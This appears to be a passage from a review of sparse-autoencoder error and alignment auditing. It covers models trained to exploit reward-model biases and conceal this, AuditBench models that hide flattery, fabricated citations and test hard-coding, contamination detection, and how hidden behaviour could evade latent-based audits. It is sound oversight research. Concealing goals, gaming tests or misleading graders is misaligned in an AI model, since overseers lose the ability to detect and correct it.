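Some of what an SAE leaves out isn't useful. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how strongly a small change in each direction at two layers of Gemma 2 2B affects the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They kept the 1,536 most influential directions and removed the other 768 from the activation.

Before training any SAE, they tested probes that used only a few coordinates of the activation. On 36 classification tasks, these probes did better after the removal. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the probes did about as well as before at one layer and slightly better at the other. The probes did no worse even when only 768 directions were kept.

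Removing directions can't add information, so individual coordinates must have become more informative to produce the improvement. A dense probe that uses every coordinate might still lose accuracy. The tasks also cover ordinary properties such as sentiment, news topics and programming languages, so they are a poor test for rare behaviours.

The dropped directions mattered to the model's predictions. Without them, the model lost 5% of its performance at layer 12 and 8% at layer 20, on a lenient scale where zeroing the activation counts as a 100% loss. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues warn that a direction with little average influence may matter in particular contexts.

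Ranking SAEs by explained variance can also give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's predictions. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at four layers of Pythia 1.4B. Much of the activation at one layer is a linear function of the activation at an earlier one, so they predicted each layer's activation from the previous of these four layers and trained the SAE only on the difference between the actual and predicted activations. To reconstruct the full activation, they added the SAE's output to a prediction from the previous layer's reconstruction.

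These SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. Yet they preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level when the researchers computed reconstructions from the model's original activations and used them at all four layers. With 320 active latents per layer, the model's loss was 2.398, close to the original 2.260. Classifiers restricted to five latents were also more accurate on the new SAEs, with 87.9% accuracy against 84.9% at the sparsest setting.

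The advantage was less consistent when each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. In that setting, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320. The two designs also aren't equally sparse. At the last of the four layers, the new design's reconstruction uses the active latents of all four SAEs, while an ordinary reconstruction uses those of only one. Some of the improvement may come from these extra latents.

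## What an audit of learned features could miss

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for unwanted goals or behaviour. SAE latents suit this search because auditors don't have to say in advance what they are looking for. But the evidence may be in the error term, which auditors don't examine if they look only at the latents.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing methods by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

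The model's objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it acquired this objective. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

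Anthropic researchers found a latent for reward-model bias near the middle of the network. The invented documents are among the texts that activate such a latent, so an auditor can use it to find them. Semantic search, which matches documents by meaning instead of exact wording, can also find them. Marks called semantic search a good baseline for this game and concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised.

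In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with an AI agent, because people can't play the same game twice. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its latents. It found the objective in 13% of runs. In the others, it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

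Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This would be expected, because a latent for a concept that never occurs in the SAE's training data doesn't reduce its training loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that the successful SAE was in effect a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and that an auditor with access to those documents could have searched them directly.

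### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text and with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses ordinary language instead of a dictionary of learned features. An NLA consists of two language models, one that writes a short description of an activation and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

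Agents with the NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. The SAE did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. Its latents revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

The NLA's success doesn't show that this idea was in the part of the activation that the SAE missed, because NLAs have large errors too. Those in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so they missed 20% to 40%. The Gemma Scope SAE that Tiwari and colleagues measured missed about 21%, although on a different model. The NLA therefore probably didn't succeed by reconstructing more of the activation.

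The NLA also had information that the SAE lacked. Both of its language models started as copies of the model under audit, which had been trained on the invented documents. The activation may have encoded a trace of the idea, or it may have encoded only a chocolate recipe, with the NLA adding the rest from what it had learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an NLA could in principle infer more than the activation encodes.

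Giving the NLA the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation would help to show whether the missing information was in the latents or in the error. If the NLA's description still mentioned reward-model bias, the latents contained enough information and the agents had failed to read it. If those mentions disappeared while the rest of the description stayed accurate, the information was probably in the error.

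NLA descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction error fell.

Some of the content of NLA descriptions does affect the model. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited an NLA description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

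NLAs may also miss some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, if the model can't put it into words. Their results also depend on the layer. In the model with the hidden objective, NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so auditors can't practically apply it to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

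### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single model with one objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

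With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE latents provided little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
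| None | 1 |
| SAE latents | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations | 14 |
| Automated prefilling, which chooses the first words of the model's answers | 15 |
| Automated text completion | 15 |

The latents had suggested AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

Information left in the error could explain some of the failures, but the agent also missed clues that were in the latents. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE tool showed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating. The tool also discarded evidence by showing only the 50 strongest latents at each token and leaving out tokens where those latents had no common theme.

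### Detecting contaminated fine-tuning

Auditors have an easier task when they can compare a fine-tuned model with a trusted original. *CANARY* does this to detect whether someone mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. It runs both models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and subtracts one activation from the other:

Δx = x(fine-tuned) − x(original)

It then passes Δx through an SAE trained on the original model, zeroes the latents that appear to reflect writing style, and uses the squared length of the result as a score. A model is suspect if its average score is much higher than that of a harmlessly fine-tuned model.

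In the main experiment, the fine-tuning data was medical advice. When only 1% of it was harmful, the scores separated contaminated from clean models with an AUROC of 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.997 to 1.000). A method that searched the models' output for harmful text found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the scores did not detect every change caused by fine-tuning.

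The perfect score probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly. The average scores of clean and contaminated models were 3.28 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores were normally distributed. The result at 1% contamination also comes from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. When the researcher tested four models with 5% contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three and about 0.82 for the fourth. None had much more than 2 billion parameters, and the only harm tested was bad medical advice. In tests of deliberate evasion, the AUROC ranged from about 0.82 to 1.00.

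*CANARY* ignores the error because its score measures only the SAE's output. The SAEs explained 74% to 88% of the variance in the original models' activations, but the method applies them to differences between activations, and Prasanth found that SAEs can reconstruct such differences very badly. The detection results therefore show that the latents capture enough of the change to reveal this kind of contamination, but not how much of the change the SAE missed.

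In a separate test on individual prompts, the SAE-based score identified harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the length of the whole difference. But comparing the two models' output probabilities, without an SAE, also gave 0.96, and a linear probe trained on labelled prompts reached 1.00.

### The argument for escape

A dictionary-based audit can fail because the auditor misreads the latents or never looks at the right ones. Missing information in the error would be a more serious problem, because even a perfect reading of the latents wouldn't reveal it. The argument that an unwanted behaviour could escape in this way has four premises:

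1. The audit inspects only the latents.
2. The information behind the behaviour lies mainly in the error term.
3. The model acts on that information.
4. The auditors have no labelled examples with which to train a probe for it.

Published audits usually inspect more than latents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with new models, combine tests of behaviour with several kinds of internal evidence. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for instance, includes probes for whether the model represents that it is being tested, and experiments that inhibit those representations. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from late in its training, so the SAE could learn concepts that an earlier version lacked. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".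 Anthropic also applied an NLA to the same model, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader.

Even so, a particular conclusion in a system card can rest mostly on internal evidence. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well interpretability tools explain behaviour by giving an AI agent a transcript and asking whether a certain change to the prompt would change what the model did. Agents that could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

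The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours were mostly simpler than those in system cards, and that the tools may be more useful for the more complex ones. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and separating what the tools reveal from what is already visible in the transcript.

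The evidence does not fully establish that important information lies mainly in the error, because the reconstruction kept some of the signal for both harmful intent and fine-tuning data. Whether an auditor would notice that signal depends on how it is distributed across latents. A weak signal in one clearly labelled latent could be easier to find than a strong one spread across a thousand.

There is better evidence that models use information in the error terms, but it comes from a harmless task, Gemma's choice of verbs. In the same experiment, much of the damage from removing the errors came from the effect on a few latents in later layers, so an auditor who inspected those layers could have seen a latent for plural subjects even if earlier dictionaries had missed the information. An audit of every layer would miss a behaviour only if the behaviour depended on information that never clearly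 affected the latents on its way to the output.

Whether auditors can get labels depends on whether they know what they are looking for. For a known risk, they can often write examples and train a dense probe, and the examples needn't show the behaviour itself, as the sleeper-agent probe demonstrated. But auditors have to suspect a kind of behaviour before they can train a probe for it, so dense probes can't replace a search for problems nobody has thought of. Auditors can use NLAs in such a search because NLAs need no labels. *CANARY* needs none either, but it requires a trusted original model.

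Each premise is plausible in some setting. The argument works only if all four are true of the same behaviour, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Listing every feature or finding some of them

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature of a model, so that auditors could check the list and rule out dangerous ones. Marks calls this plan "enumerative safety". It requires a complete and accurate list, which an SAE with a large error can't provide. If no latent represents an intention to deceive, the intention might still be in the error. A small error wouldn't guarantee a complete and accurate list either, as Gao and colleagues' example of an infinitely wide SAE shows.

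Marks never relied on a complete list of features. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a vague, approximate kind. On this view, an SAE's error makes it less useful but doesn't defeat its purpose.

Marks also attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in overseeing a model when the problem is known but no data can isolate it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. Examples on which both strategies give the same answer can't distinguish them, but examining the concepts the model uses might. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

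Peng and colleagues put more weight on using SAEs to discover concepts. They observe that SAEs have done badly when a person supplies the concept, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs, but better when the task is to find the concept, as in asking what makes people click on a headline. In one study they cite, researchers used SAE latents to find that human raters often preferred toxic responses in data used to train language models.

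They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery, because once it suggests a concept, people can label examples of that concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. Auditors can rule out false leads this way, but they can still miss a concept that has no latent to suggest it.

The AuditBench results somewhat weaken the case for using latents for discovery, since the task was to search for a hidden behaviour. Latents led the agent to the model that opposed AI regulation, but other tools found it more often, and latents rarely helped with the remaining models. A partial dictionary can show that a concept is present but not that one is absent. Its value for discovery depends on whether it reveals things that are missed by methods requiring fewer resources.

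### Reporting and monitoring the error

An SAE's average error on web text is a poor guide to its error on the prompts in an audit. Auditors can measure the error on those prompts. For properties they can label, they can also train the same type of probe on the activations and on the reconstructions and publish both results.

For a known behaviour, a more direct test is to replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and see whether the behaviour continues. If a model that flatters users still does so, the latents at that layer carry enough information to produce flattery. If it stops, auditors need to check that the model can still do other tasks of similar difficulty, because the replacement may have damaged it more generally.

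Auditors can also flag inputs with unusually large reconstruction errors, without needing a list of dangers. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They grouped similar safe prompts and adapted an SAE to each group, keeping only the latents that group needed. They then scored each new prompt by how badly the SAE for the nearest group reconstructed its activation.

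Across six models, the size of the error separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe prompts reached 0.97 to 0.99. Large errors are therefore a useful warning sign when labels are unavailable, but a much weaker one than a trained probe. Another of Chen and colleagues' methods, which measured how far the latents were from their usual values, reached 0.76 to 0.94. So the error had no consistent advantage over the latents, even for detecting unusual prompts.

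A flag of this kind might catch the request, written with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing code, where error nodes dominated Anthropic's attribution graph. It would be less likely to catch a model that pursues a hidden goal while answering ordinary questions. An auditor also can't tell from the error's length what it contains, as the toy example of formal and informal French showed.

For known risks, auditors can train a probe on the error to check whether it contains relevant information. Shrinkage can leave information in the error that the latents also capture, so auditors need to compare the result with that of the same kind of probe trained on the reconstruction. If the error probe does much better, the latents are a poor guide to that risk, and auditors should monitor it with a dense probe.

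### Keeping the error when editing latents

The error also matters when auditors change latents to test a model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audited image generators that developers had edited to stop them drawing a certain concept. The researchers used latents that had responded to the concept in the original model to change the edited models' activations, then checked whether the concept reappeared in the images. It often did for everyday objects such as bicycles, but seldom for most artistic styles.

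They kept the error unchanged in every edit. If δ is the change to the latents, the new activation is

x′ = D(f + δ) + c + e = x + Dδ

Because the edit keeps the error term e, it changes the activation only by adding Dδ. If e were dropped, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in the image came from Dδ or from the loss of e.

This also means that a successful edit is not evidence that the dictionary is complete, because an edit needs only a few good directions. In one test, Shi, Wei and colleagues used an SAE that explained 47% of the variance instead of 78%, and the concept came back just as often.

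If adding directions to the edited model brings a concept back, that doesn't prove the model had retained it, because the directions themselves carry information from the original model. Failing to bring the concept back doesn't prove it was gone either, since other directions or a stronger change might restore it.
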